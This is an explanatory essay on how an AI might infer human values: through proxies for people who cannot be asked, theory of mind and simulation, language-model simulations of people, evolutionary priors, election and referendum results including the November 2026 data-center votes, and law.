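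The Polis score has a related weakness. It multiplies the groups' levels of agreement, so an organised bloc large enough to form its own opinion group could keep any statement out by voting against it. Rules that protect minorities more will often also give more power to people who misreport their views. Economists have proved that under common conditions no voting rule can remove every incentive to misreport.

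Some ways of changing people's values are acceptable, such as teaching ethics or making a good argument. Baum concludes that designers need a separate standard for telling acceptable from unacceptable influence. They can't get it by asking the public, because the influence in question may already have shaped the public's answers.

### People who cannot be asked

Some of those affected by AI can't answer questions, including babies, people with severe dementia, future generations and animals. Baum calls the decision about who counts "standing", and argues that a designer can't settle it by consulting society, because someone must first decide who belongs to that society.

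Other people can answer for those who can't speak for themselves. Parents speak for young children and relatives for patients, and they often know a lot about what the person enjoys or fears. But parents and relatives also have interests of their own, such as wanting a quiet evening or an end to expensive care. Another option is to predict what someone would want by imagining their situation. This doesn't require anyone to speak for them, but it depends on how accurately their situation is imagined.

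In consultations, people already give some answers on behalf of others. In the 1,500 open answers, people often said that an AI should be suitable for the user's age when children might use it. This is useful evidence of what adults want for children, but a ten-year-old who would rather play on the computer than do homework might have answered differently. The list of questions in the moral graph project included the parent's question but not the child's.

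## Predicting what people want by imagining their point of view

When an AI can't ask people what they want, it could use what it knows about them to imagine the situation from their point of view and predict their answer.

### Simulation and theory

One way to predict what someone wants is simulation, in which the predictor uses its own mind as a model of theirs. It imagines being in the other person's position and assumes that they would want what it would want there. The alternative is to combine a general theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions with facts about the person.

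Suppose someone planning a surprise party for a colleague imagines walking into a room full of friends, feels pleased, and books the room. They have predicted the colleague's reaction by simulation. If they then cancel the booking because they remember that the colleague is shy and that shy people tend to dislike sudden attention, they are using theory.

Most people predict what someone wants by using both their own minds and their theories about that person, and the two methods go wrong in different ways. Relying on one's own mind, which psychologists call projection, gives insight when two people see things alike and causes misunderstanding when they don't, according to *Adolescents’ Preferred and Inferred Strategies for Being Accurately Understood by Their Parents*. Theories about a person can be wrong because people remember poorly and tend to treat behaviour as a sign of what someone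 thinks or feels while ignoring the circumstances.

Neither method requires the predictor to care about the person. *Victim impact statements limit the effects of perspective taking on juror decisions* distinguishes perspective taking (imagining someone's thoughts and feelings) from empathic concern (feeling with or for them). A swindler can predict what will frighten a pensioner, and in Gorman and Armstrong's simulation, the recommender that knew everything about its users harmed them most. An AI that predicts distress accurately therefore needs a separate reason to prevent it. Concern also doesn't guarantee understanding. *Perspective-taking increases emotionality and empathy but does not reduce harmful biases* reports that people who took the perspective of American Indians felt more empathy but kept their harmful biases.

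### Inferring a desire and a belief from one action

Bayesian theory of mind is a mathematical version of the theory approach. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) introduce it in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* with the example of a student, Harold, who crosses the campus to the library and finds the door locked. He probably wanted a book and believed the library was open. But he may instead have been almost sure it was closed and needed the book so badly that he went anyway.

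Most of the methods for learning from behaviour described earlier infer only what a person wants, and take what the person knew as given. This one infers both together. The observer assumes that people notice what is in their line of sight, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and usually choose actions that they expect to satisfy their desires at little cost. The "usually" is the same Boltzmann formula as before. The observer then works out how likely the action would be under each combination of belief and desire:

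P(belief, desire | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

Suppose Harold makes his trip at midnight on a Saturday. The book is worth 20 points to him if he needs it badly and 5 if he is only curious, and the walk subtracts 2. He puts the chance that the library is open at either 90% or 10%. If he needs the book and thinks the chance is 10%, the walk has an expected value of 0.1 × 20 − 2 = 0. Staying at home is also worth 0, so with β = 1 he goes half the time. The observer starts out thinking the two levels of need are equally likely, and that only one student in ten would expect the library to be open at that hour.

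| Harold's need for the book | His estimate that the library is open | Probability before | P(he walks there) | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs it badly | 90% | 5% | 1.00 | 12% |
| Needs it badly | 10% | 45% | 0.50 | 56% |
| Only curious | 90% | 5% | 0.92 | 11% |
| Only curious | 10% | 45% | 0.18 | 20% |

The walk raises the probability that he needs the book badly from 50% to 68%, and the probability that he expected the library to be open from 10% to nearly a quarter. If he had gone at noon on a Tuesday, when 90% of students would expect it to be open, the probability that he needs the book badly would have risen only to 53%, because nearly anyone who wanted a book would have gone.

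Baker and colleagues mention another explanation. If Harold is carrying a book that is due tomorrow, he may know that the library is closed and want to use the night drop box. An observer that hadn't thought of the drop box would divide all the probability among the four rows of the table, all of which are wrong. This seriously limits the method outside the laboratory. *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds* points out that the method has proved successful in settings with only a few possible beliefs and desires.

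In the experiments, participants watched an animated student look for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots, one hidden behind a building. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Participants judged that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck there, although it never appears in the scene. A model that assumes the student knows where every truck is can't explain these judgements, because it doesn't allow for false beliefs.

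In 2011, the full model matched the ratings of 16 participants substantially better than two simplified versions did. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues confirmed this result in two further experiments, reported in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017). They also found that simple rules about movement, such as "people want what they walk towards", were not enough to explain participants' ratings.

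These experiments are good tests of how people interpret one another, but they can't measure how often people are right. The student was a marker on a screen with no real favourite food, so the researchers could only compare the model's guesses with the participants' guesses. The method also assumes that people act fairly sensibly on their beliefs. In five of the 2011 scenes, the student took a route that no belief or desire in the model could justify, and the researchers had to analyse those scenes separately.

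### How accurately people imagine one another

To measure how accurate a prediction is, researchers need to check it against a real person's answers. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley ran 25 experiments on whether imagining another person's point of view helps people judge that person more accurately. Of 336 people who read about some of the tests, about two thirds predicted that participants told to take the other person's perspective would be more accurate.

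The first 24 experiments compared people who received that instruction with people who received none. Some participants had to recognise emotions, fake smiles or lies in strangers, and others predicted which films, jokes or activities a stranger or their own partner would like. The last experiment added a group who could ask their partner. In 104 couples, together for ten years on average, one partner predicted how far the other would agree with 20 statements on a seven-point scale. Random guessing would get about three exactly right.

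| What the predictor did beforehand | Exactly right, out of 20 | Predictor's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined and described a day in the partner's life | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked the partner about half the statements (two groups) | 6.4 and 7.4 | 13.5 and 14.5 |
| Asked the partner about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

The difference between the first two rows could be chance, but people who imagined the other person's point of view did significantly worse on another measure, the average distance between predictions and true answers. Over all 25 experiments, doing this made people slightly less accurate, by 0.23 standard deviations. The last column shows that predictors thought they had got more than twice as many right as they had. The couples who had asked were hardly more confident than the others, so people can't easily tell which method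 is working.

Imagining another person's perspective tended to make people rely less on their own opinions, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate. People's own opinions are often a good guide to what others think. Eyal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which married people would have predicted their spouses' answers better by assuming that they agreed on everything. If a couple agrees on 70% of questions, assuming agreement gives the right answer 70% of the time, and a more thoughtful method is only an improvement if it is right more often than that.

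The experiments show that trying harder to imagine someone's point of view doesn't improve predictions when the predictor has no new information. They don't show that imagination is useless, because people in the comparison group were also trying to predict someone else's answers and presumably used some imagination without being told to.

The test also favours asking, because predictors had to guess what their partners would write down only a few minutes after discussing the same statements. If a partner exaggerated their love of healthy food both times, a predictor who repeated the exaggeration would be marked correct despite being wrong about the value. But asking helped only with the statements the couple had discussed. The researchers had chosen unrelated statements, so knowing a partner's answer to one was little help in predicting the rest. Real values are probably more connected,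 so each answer would help predict more of them.

Even people who know each other well can misjudge what it is like to be in a different physical or emotional state. The economist George Loewenstein called this the hot-cold empathy gap. "Hot" states include hunger, pain, fear and anger. In a 2003 study by Leaf Van Boven and Loewenstein, people at a gym imagined hikers lost in the woods without food or water. Those who had just exercised were more likely to say that thirst would trouble the hikers more than hunger. They seemed to predict how they would feel themselves and then assume the hikers would feel the same.

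The gap also affects people's predictions about themselves. A healthy person who writes down which treatments they would refuse if seriously ill is predicting what they would want in a state they may never have experienced. So a calm answer given in advance is not always better evidence for an AI than a prediction based on people who have had the illness.

Being in the same situation as someone can help in predicting how they feel. Eyal and colleagues describe an experiment in which people guessed how someone felt about a series of emotional pictures. Those who saw the pictures were far more accurate than those who watched the person's face, although people expected to learn a lot from faces. But it is easy to recreate the wrong situation. For example, a sighted person who walks around a room in a blindfold learns little about being blind for life.

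### Projection by an AI

People can fairly safely assume that others would feel as they would, because they have so much in common. Nearly everyone feels pain, needs sleep, grows old and depends on other people, so someone who imagines being locked out in the snow will be roughly right about how most strangers would feel. An AI may have none of these traits. If developers can pause a system for a week and restart it with nothing lost, the system might judge a patient's week in a coma by its own case and treat it as a harmless delay, overlooking the fear of the patient's children, the lost wages and the weeks of learning to walk again.

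An AI's projection errors would also be harder to correct than people's. When people project, some overestimate how much a neighbour likes parties and others underestimate it, so some of the errors cancel out, whereas a widely used AI would make the same mistake about everyone. *Lifting the curse of knowing* notes that people who rely on their own view overestimate how similar other people's views are. An AI that did the same might therefore not ask people what they want.

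An AI doesn't get hungry or angry, so its predictions needn't change with its own state, as the predictions of the people at the gym did. Training might also reduce projection. In *How to eliminate (and even reverse) egocentric bias in perspective taking*, practice removed people's bias towards their own viewpoint when they responded to objects seen from someone else's position, though nobody knows whether practice would do the same for preferences. An AI should probably predict human needs from evidence about humans, as the theory approach does, and never from what it would want itself.

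### Language models as simulated people

Language models are unusual because they learn from an enormous amount of text in which people describe what they want. A model can therefore imitate someone without sharing their needs. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested how accurately a model could imitate particular people. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave a language model each transcript and asked it to answer questions from a long-running national survey as that person would.

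The model gave the same answer as the real person about 69% of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers only 81% of the time. The researchers divided the first figure by the second and reported an accuracy of 0.85, meaning the model matched people's answers 85% as often as they matched their own. Models that knew only basic facts such as age, sex and political views scored about 0.71. The first model did worse in economic games, where people decide how to divide or invest real money, with a comparable score of 0.66.

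The 0.85 is impressive but easy to overinterpret. If 80% of people answer "yes" to a question, a program that always outputs "yes" is right 80% of the time without using any information about the individual. The 0.14 gain over predictions from basic facts better measures what the interviews added. The score also counts a prediction as correct when it matches the person's own answer, even if that answer is untrue. If someone hides a prejudice in the survey and the model predicts this, the prediction is correct, but an AI that used it as evidence of the person's values would be wrong. The method began with two hours of questions, so it supports Eyal and colleagues' advice to ask people.

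Other researchers simulate whole populations. *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, arranged in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as universalism and benevolence, tend to go together, while opposite ones, such as universalism and power, tend to conflict. The researchers told seven language models to imagine being a person who greatly values one of the ten and fill in a standard 40-item questionnaire. They then combined the answers into a simulated population and checked whether its values were related to one another as they are in human studies. The models scored about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

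The score depended partly on the mix. About 53% of people have no single dominant value, so a population made up entirely of power-lovers, traditionalists and others with one dominant value is unrealistic. Using a model without any instructions about values to represent that 53% gave the best results, averaging 0.83 compared with 0.79 for an equal mix of the ten.

The simulated people's values also predicted their behaviour, such as which charities they would support, in roughly the way human values do. The average correlation between the simulated and human patterns was 0.59. When the models received a completed questionnaire instead of a description of the person's main value, the correlation fell to 0.42. The lower figure is more relevant to value learning, because an AI working with a real person gets answers and has to infer the values behind them.

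These results show that language models have learned which values tend to go together. They may have learned this partly from psychology textbooks, since the instructions used Schwartz's descriptions of the values. A simulation can reproduce these relationships without showing how many people hold each value. Yehudai and colleagues took that information from studies of real people.

Models left to themselves seem to get the numbers badly wrong. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, asked each of 106 models 150,000 questions and placed the answers on the same ten scales as those of about 95,000 people who had taken the World Values Survey. The people fell into five broad types:

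| Type | Share of people | Typical values |
|---|---|---|
| Curious idealist | 37.1% | Stimulation, self-direction |
| Quiet conformist | 24.4% | Low on all ten |
| Conventional authority | 14.4% | Power, with little interest in stimulation |
| Driven achiever | 13.7% | Power, self-direction |
| Dynamic challenger | 10.5% | Very high stimulation, power and self-direction |

The leading models clustered tightly at the edge of this range, mostly near the dynamic challengers, the rarest type. The two most different countries were 0.48 apart on the researchers' measure, and most models were further than that from even the most similar country. Eleven of 21 representative models varied less in their answers than the people of any single country. Some of the distance may come from the method, because people answered a survey and models responded to scenarios written for the study.

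Zhang and colleagues measured the models' own answers, not their imitations of people, so their result doesn't contradict the other two studies. But it raises doubt about the method that worked best for Yehudai and colleagues, who let a model without instructions represent half of humanity. A simulation that has little information about a person could also default to the model's own answers. A quiet conformist who had said nothing about risk might then get a prediction better suited to a dynamic challenger. Simulating more people wouldn't reveal the error, because 1,000 simulated respondents from one model all share its mistakes.

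### Attitudes to things that have never happened

Simulations are easiest to check on questions that people have already answered. An AI that can change the world in new ways also needs to predict attitudes that nobody has expressed. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* calls this the value generalization problem. A person's values cover a huge number of possible outcomes, but the person can show or state an attitude to only some of them. A learner could match every attitude it has observed and still be wrong about any of the rest. The problem gets worse as AI becomes more capable. A system that picks songs needs to predict only people's attitudes to music, while one that can redesign a city or cause a new kind of disaster needs to predict how people would feel about those outcomes.

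Statistics can predict some of what people want. A music service can predict whether someone will like a band they have never heard, because millions of other people have heard it. This doesn't work for a technology that doesn't exist yet, or for a choice that depends on one family's history.

The paper's solution, inferring new values from known ones, relies on the fact that people value many things because of what those things lead to. They don't want the scorpion in the bedroom, for example, because it threatens their health. The paper expresses this in a formula:

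V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x), added up over every outcome x that o affects

Here r(o) is how much the person values the outcome o for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value of x, according to the person's own beliefs. Take a woman called Miriam, who is deciding whether to have a flu vaccination. Suppose that having flu is worth −100 to her, that she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%, and that the injection itself is worth −2. Then

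V(vaccination) = −2 + (0.10 − 0.04) × 100 = +4

By imagining a person's point of view, an AI can predict that she will want a flu vaccine even if it has never seen her choose whether to get one. A standard learner that watched her get vaccinated might conclude that she enjoys vaccinations, which is the confusion of means and ends that Marklund and colleagues warn about. It could not then predict that she would also welcome a pill that prevents flu.

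The formula uses Miriam's beliefs, so the AI has to infer those too. If she thinks the vaccine does nothing, the formula gives it a value of −2 for her, even though she would want it if she knew the facts. The paper leaves open whether an AI should follow what she wants now or what she would want if she knew the facts.

This approach seems right for scorpions and vaccines, and for most catastrophes. A disaster that would kill millions of people threatens almost everything they care about, so an AI hardly needs a survey to know that they would oppose it. It is harder to predict r(o), the value of a new thing for its own sake. Suppose a company offers meat grown harmlessly from donated human cells. Even if it were cheap, healthy and kind to animals, and had only positive effects on other known values, many people might find it disgusting or degrading. An AI could try to trace that reaction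 to a deeper value, such as respect for the human body, but it would already need to know about that value and how far it extends, which people themselves might not know until the product existed.

### Human nature as a starting assumption

Every prediction of this kind depends on the learner's prior, the probabilities it starts with. Some writers on AI alignment propose basing the prior on evolutionary psychology, which studies how natural selection shaped the mind. They define human values as the preferences and moral intuitions that nearly all people share because their ancestors evolved them. These include a liking for flowers and mild weather, love of one's children, and a sense of fairness.

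Such a prior would let a learner predict confidently how people it has never observed will behave. It could also help explain why people sometimes want what harms them. A strong taste for sugar and fat was useful when both were scarce, but it makes people ill now that every shop sells them. An AI that knew this would have a reason, which purchase records alone can't provide, to suspect that buying a third doughnut is poor evidence of what the buyer values.

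An AI can infer from human evolution that people don't want it to kill everyone, but not how they want to balance individual freedom against social cohesion, where societies have made very different choices. People who share the same evolved nature still divide about evenly on many political questions, so the AI can't use an evolutionary prior to tell which side a particular person is on. Hypotheses about why a trait evolved are also much easier to invent than to test. A learner that trusted them too much would need a lot of evidence before it recognised someone unusual.

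A deeper objection is that evolved attitudes may deserve correction. People seem to have evolved loyalty to their own group and a desire for status and dominance, as well as kindness. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine arguments that the origin of such attitudes undermines them. They adapt a thought experiment about a person who believes baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that someone gave them a pill that produces this belief. The belief might still be true, but the person no longer has a good reason to hold it. According to the debunking argument, natural selection is like the pill, because it favoured attitudes that helped people survive and reproduce, whether or not those attitudes were morally correct.

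Some versions of the argument target particular attitudes, such as the wish to see wrongdoers suffer or the belief that humans matter more than animals. Versions that target all moral beliefs at once are harder to accept, and they would leave an AI with nothing to aim at, since any judgement about how to correct our values would be open to the same doubt. Philosophers who think morality depends on human attitudes have a partial reply. If there is no moral truth independent of those attitudes, evolution can't have led people away from it. Dale and Saad answer that even on this view, people might give up some attitudes after learning where they came from.

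The debunking argument doesn't make evolution less useful for predicting what people want now. If natural selection gave people a desire for revenge, a prior that includes this desire will predict their behaviour better, even if the desire is bad. The argument applies when an AI acts on the prediction. An AI that satisfied every evolved desire might help people take revenge, while one that corrected such desires would need to know which ones to leave alone. Dale and Saad describe a system that learns to reject prejudice against other species because it comes from tribal instincts, and then rejects the special importance of friends and family for the same reason.

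Designers could leave the decision to the people concerned by explaining where an attitude probably came from and asking whether they still want an AI to act on it. Many might give up the wish for revenge but keep the special concern for their children. The correction would then be closer to what people endorse on reflection, but it would again depend on asking them. Predicting their answers instead would be least reliable for questions that few people have ever considered.

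## Reading values from elections and laws

In an election, millions of people answer the same question, and the result affects them. That gives votes an advantage over surveys, where little depends on the answer. But several steps separate what voters care about from who wins and which laws pass, and an AI that learns from these outcomes has to account for each step to infer what voters value.

### From a value to a law

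Suppose a woman wants poor families in her town to be able to heat their homes.

1. She forms a belief about policy. She supports a cap on energy prices because she thinks it would help. Her neighbour cares just as much about poor families but expects a cap to cause shortages, so he opposes it. Their opinions on the cap hide the fact that they share a value.
2. Parties offer options. One candidate supports the cap and wants to close the library, while the other opposes the cap and would keep the library open. Neither proposes insulating houses, which she would have liked best.
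3. She marks a ballot. Her cross doesn't show whether the cap or the library decided her vote, how strongly she felt, or whom she would have picked second.
4. Officials count the ballots. Under another counting rule, the same voters might have produced a different winner.
5. The winner tries to pass a law. Coalition partners, lobbyists, courts and budgets all change it, and the final version may cap prices only for pensioners.

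The losses add up quickly. If the outcome of each of the five steps has an 80% chance of pointing the same way as the step before, and the errors are independent, the law matches the original value only 54% of the time, and its likelihood ratio is about 1.2. An AI that also has opinion polls, party programmes and ballot counts can do better, because it has to guess what happened at fewer steps.

### One set of voters, three winners

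The counting rule alone can change the result completely. Suppose 100 people rank three candidates:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | B | A |
| 25 | B | C | A |

- Under plurality, each voter names one candidate and the one with the most votes wins. A wins with 40.
- In a runoff between the top two, B drops out and B's 25 supporters move to C, who beats A by 60 to 40.
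- In head-to-head comparisons, B beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35.

Candidate A wins the plurality vote even though 60 of the 100 voters like A least. The plurality order (A, C, B) is the reverse of the head-to-head order (B, C, A).

An AI with everyone's full ranking could see all this, but many ballots record only a first choice. If the supporters of B and C had all ranked A second, the plurality count would have been the same, but A would have beaten B 75 to 25 and C 65 to 35. So the count doesn't show whether most people find A acceptable or strongly dislike A.

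### What Arrow's theorem adds

It would be natural to look for a better rule. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings into a collective ranking can meet five conditions at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets them out:

- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
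- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Head-to-head voting fails the second condition. If three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Real preferences are often more orderly than the theorem allows for, so the political scientist William Riker's conclusion that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea seems too strong. In the example with 100 voters, the candidates could stand on a line from A to C with B in the middle, with each voter liking candidates less the further they are from that voter's favourite. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters, such preferences never produce a cycle and the middle voter's favourite wins every head-to-head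 vote. The example has an even number of voters, but B still wins because both middle voters favour B. Discussion may also bring people's preferences closer to this pattern.

Another way to avoid the problem is to collect more information than rankings provide. If voters grade each option, say from "excellent" to "terrible", ordering the options by their median grade satisfies versions of all five conditions.

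Under Arrow's theorem, an AI could know everyone's ranking perfectly and still have no neutral way to say what they want as a group. Someone has to decide which of the theorem's conditions to give up. The AI can't work that out from the rankings, just as it can't work out from behaviour which choices are mistakes.

### When a majority is likely to be right

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet gave a mathematical reason to trust majorities. Suppose a question has a correct answer, each of n voters has the same probability p of getting it right, p is above one half, and their errors are independent. Then

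P(majority is right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If each voter is right 55% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9% of the time.

This changes when voters share a source of error. Suppose that one time in five a false news story misleads the town, and each voter is then right only 40% of the time. Otherwise each is right 58.75% of the time, which keeps the average at 55%. A majority vote among 101 people is now right only 77% of the time. Adding voters cannot raise this above 80%, because when the story misleads the town, a larger group is more likely to reach the wrong answer. Secret ballots don't help, since the voters aren't copying one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* defends a more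 modest conclusion, that larger groups are more reliable but not infallible.

The theorem also assumes that the question being voted on has a correct answer. There is one for a factual question, such as whether a price cap would cause shortages, but there may be none when people vote on whether warm homes matter more than a library. Condorcet's argument therefore supports treating votes mainly as evidence about facts.

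Election results could be evidence about values if each voter judged only what would suit them personally. Suppose an option would suit 60% of people, and everyone judges their own case correctly 55% of the time. The option then gets about 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 51% of the vote. In a large electorate it will almost certainly win, but the margin greatly understates how many people it suits.

### Votes that don't name the voter's favourite

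Under plurality, B's 25 supporters in the example can keep A, whom they like least, from winning if they all vote for C. But 42% of C's votes would then come from people who prefer B, and an AI that took every vote as a first choice would conclude that nobody supports B.

Voters can still gain by misreporting their preferences when they are asked for full rankings. The Borda count, for example, gives each candidate points according to their place in each voter's ranking. With four candidates, first place is worth 4 points and last place 1. Suppose one voter ranks them A, B, C, D and two rank them B, A, C, D. B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter instead ranks B last, B falls to 9 points and A wins. Borda, an eighteenth-century Frenchman, is said to have replied to this objection that he intended his method for honest people.

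People may also vote to express something, with little thought for the result. Suppose a tax would cost a man $1,000 a year and his vote has a one in a million chance of deciding whether it passes. Voting for it costs him a tenth of a cent on average, so he can support it because it feels generous or because his friends do. Such a vote may be better evidence of his moral beliefs than anything he buys, since self-interest hardly affects it, but it is poor evidence of what he would give up for those beliefs.

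### Who votes, and how much they care

Suppose 60 out of 100 people mildly oppose a new road and 40 badly want it. If 30% of the opponents and 60% of the supporters vote, the road wins by 24 votes to 18. Turnout can therefore indicate how much people care, but it also depends on age, working hours and distance to the polling station. Children, most foreign residents, people not yet born and people who live just outside the voting area have no vote.

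Among those who do vote, each ballot counts the same. If a policy gives 51 voters a benefit worth 1 point each and takes 10 points from each of the other 49, it passes, although the losses are almost ten times the gains. Arrow deliberately left out strength of preference because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. An AI that takes strength of preference into account has to assume some way of comparing it between people.

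Majorities can also vote to harm a minority. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where residents vote on everything that gets built. A proposal for a mosque would probably lose. The vote would be good evidence of what most residents want, but their preference is about how other people live. Many countries protect religious freedom from majorities for this reason, so an AI that learned only from votes would miss the limits people have placed on what a majority can decide.

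Masley also argues against setting a chatbot's values by majority opinion. In one American poll, more people viewed Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, positively than negatively. Masley suggests that some may have confused Davis with Thomas Jefferson. If so, a chatbot that followed the poll would be treating a mistake about history as a value.

### Do voters punish governments for bad luck?

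Votes for or against a government are poor evidence of what people think of its policies if voters blame it for things it can't control. In *Blind Retrospection*, Achen and Bartels (2004) argued that American voters regularly do this after droughts, floods and shark attacks. Their best-known case is the New Jersey shore in the summer of 1916, when sharks killed four people and resorts were three-quarters empty. That November, President Woodrow Wilson did about 3 percentage points worse in the four beach counties than their earlier votes and results in the rest of the state would suggest.

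Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, examined all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012. On average, an attack lowered the vote share of the president's party by half a percentage point in the county where it happened, a difference that could easily be chance. They also compared coastal with inland counties in nearly 600 state elections without a shark attack. The difference was statistically significant in 27% of these comparisons, while a sound test would give a significant result in about 5%.

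Achen and Bartels (2018) agree in their reply, *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, that a typical shark attack shouldn't affect an election. They think the 1916 attacks affected one because people lost money and explicitly blamed Wilson. They also object that coastal and inland counties differ in many familiar ways, so finding other swings doesn't show that sharks had no effect on the 1916 swing.

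That is true, but the 1916 result is still weak evidence. Fowler and Hall found an effect as large as New Jersey's in 32% of their comparisons without shark attacks. Even if the attacks were certain to cause such a swing, the likelihood ratio would be only about 3. Achen and Bartels have stronger evidence from droughts and wet spells over the twentieth century, which affected far more people. They found that voters punished governments for this weather most of the time, though the effect varied a lot.

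Punishing a government after a disaster can also be reasonable. Fowler and Hall cite an argument that disasters show how well politicians prepare and respond. So if a government loses votes after a drought, an AI shouldn't conclude that farmers are irrational or have changed their minds about taxes. It should also be slow to attribute any one swing to the latest event, because such explanations are so easy to find.

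### The data center votes of November 2026

Referendums should be easier to interpret than elections, because people vote on a policy rather than on a candidate with many policies. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on local measures about data centers, which house the computers that run AI and other online services. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 47 measures in ten states, and the side favouring restrictions won 46 of them and 73% of all votes. CNBC's count was slightly lower, at 41 measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

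| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to allow data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Rule on procedure that doesn't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, set financial conditions for developers seeking a tax break and passed with 87%.

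An AI could safely infer that most people in these towns didn't want a data center nearby. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that citizens started more than half of the measures, so the towns weren't a random sample. But the opposition isn't limited to places with a campaign, since an NBC exit poll found that 76% of voters opposed a data center in their own community.

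It is much harder to tell which values led people to vote as they did. In an OpenAI-funded survey by the polling firm TrueDot, 23% of voters named higher electricity bills as their main worry, 15% harm from AI, 15% strain on the power grid and 13% water use. Mahoney also cites air pollution and the fact that data centers are more likely to be in communities of color. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), an organiser in El Paso says rural Texans resented hearing there was no money for schools while data centers received billions. Someone worried about bills, someone worried about a river and someone who thinks the tax breaks are unfair would all have voted the same way.

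Most of these reasons concern a data center's effects, not the building itself. An AI that recorded "people dislike data centers" as a value would confuse means with ends. It might then reject a data center that paid for its own power, used little water and lowered everyone's bills, even though the same voters might have welcomed it. A town would have to vote on offers with different terms to show which ones its residents would accept. Perry's measure came closest, but it only added conditions, so it doesn't show whether residents would accept a data center that met them.

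The votes also depended on beliefs that could be wrong. In another poll, 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their electricity bill. Masley thinks data centers burden their neighbours no more than other industries do, and that many of the stories about them are false. If he is right, people with the same values might vote differently once they knew the facts. An AI would have to study bills and water supplies, rather than more votes, to check whether he is right.

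Some voters seem to have wanted more say in the decision. In the TrueDot survey, 28% said their vote was affected by a feeling that politicians weren't listening, compared with 23% who cited the data centers themselves. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn four rezonings that the council had approved, even though the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed. They may have been expressing anger or guarding against the next developer. Yet the procedural rules that would have given residents more say got the least support. In Harwood, North Dakota, the one place where restrictions lost, about 75% of 430 voters rejected an independent review and public hearing for large industrial projects. Either people cared less about having a say than they claimed, or they didn't realise that these rules applied to data centers.

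Adding up local votes can also misrepresent what the country wants. Stockton University found that New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 65% opposed one in their own town, so at least a quarter opposed a local data center without opposing them nationally. If every town held a vote, all of them might reject data centers despite the even split on the national question. Local votes also leave out the many AI users who live elsewhere.

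The evidence on how much people cared is also mixed. TrueDot asked half its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half two questions, first whether those positions had influenced them at all and then how much. Only 33% said yes and then answered "a lot", "some" or something weaker. Only 3% called data centers their most important issue. Lundry notes that several candidates who campaigned against data centers won, but Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that Democrats who featured data centers in advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, so it was hard to stand out by opposing them.

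### Learning values from law

Wilmington's council approved rezonings that most voters then rejected, so an AI that inferred residents' wishes from the council's decisions would have concluded the opposite of what most voters wanted. Law still has attractions as a source. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2022) proposes that AI learn about human values from statutes, court decisions and contracts, and from the reasoning that connects them. Designers can't foresee every situation an AI will meet, just as companies can't foresee every dispute when they sign a contract. Lawyers handle this with broad standards such as "reasonable care", which courts have applied to thousands of cases. An AI that learned how judges apply these standards might handle new cases the same way. Nay also prefers law to a theory of ethics, because people haven't agreed on a theory but democracies have an accepted process for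 making and changing laws.

Law also provides some of the information that ballots lack about how strongly people value things. Prison sentences for theft and assault, or damages for a lost leg and a ruined reputation, show roughly how seriously a legal system treats each harm.

How much a law reveals about the public depends on how closely lawmakers follow public opinion. In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States. They found that the wishes of average citizens had almost no effect on whether a change was adopted, once they accounted for the wishes of wealthy people and interest groups. When 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. Three other political scientists reanalysed the data in 2017 and found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of the proposals. When they disagreed, the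 rich got their way 53% of the time.

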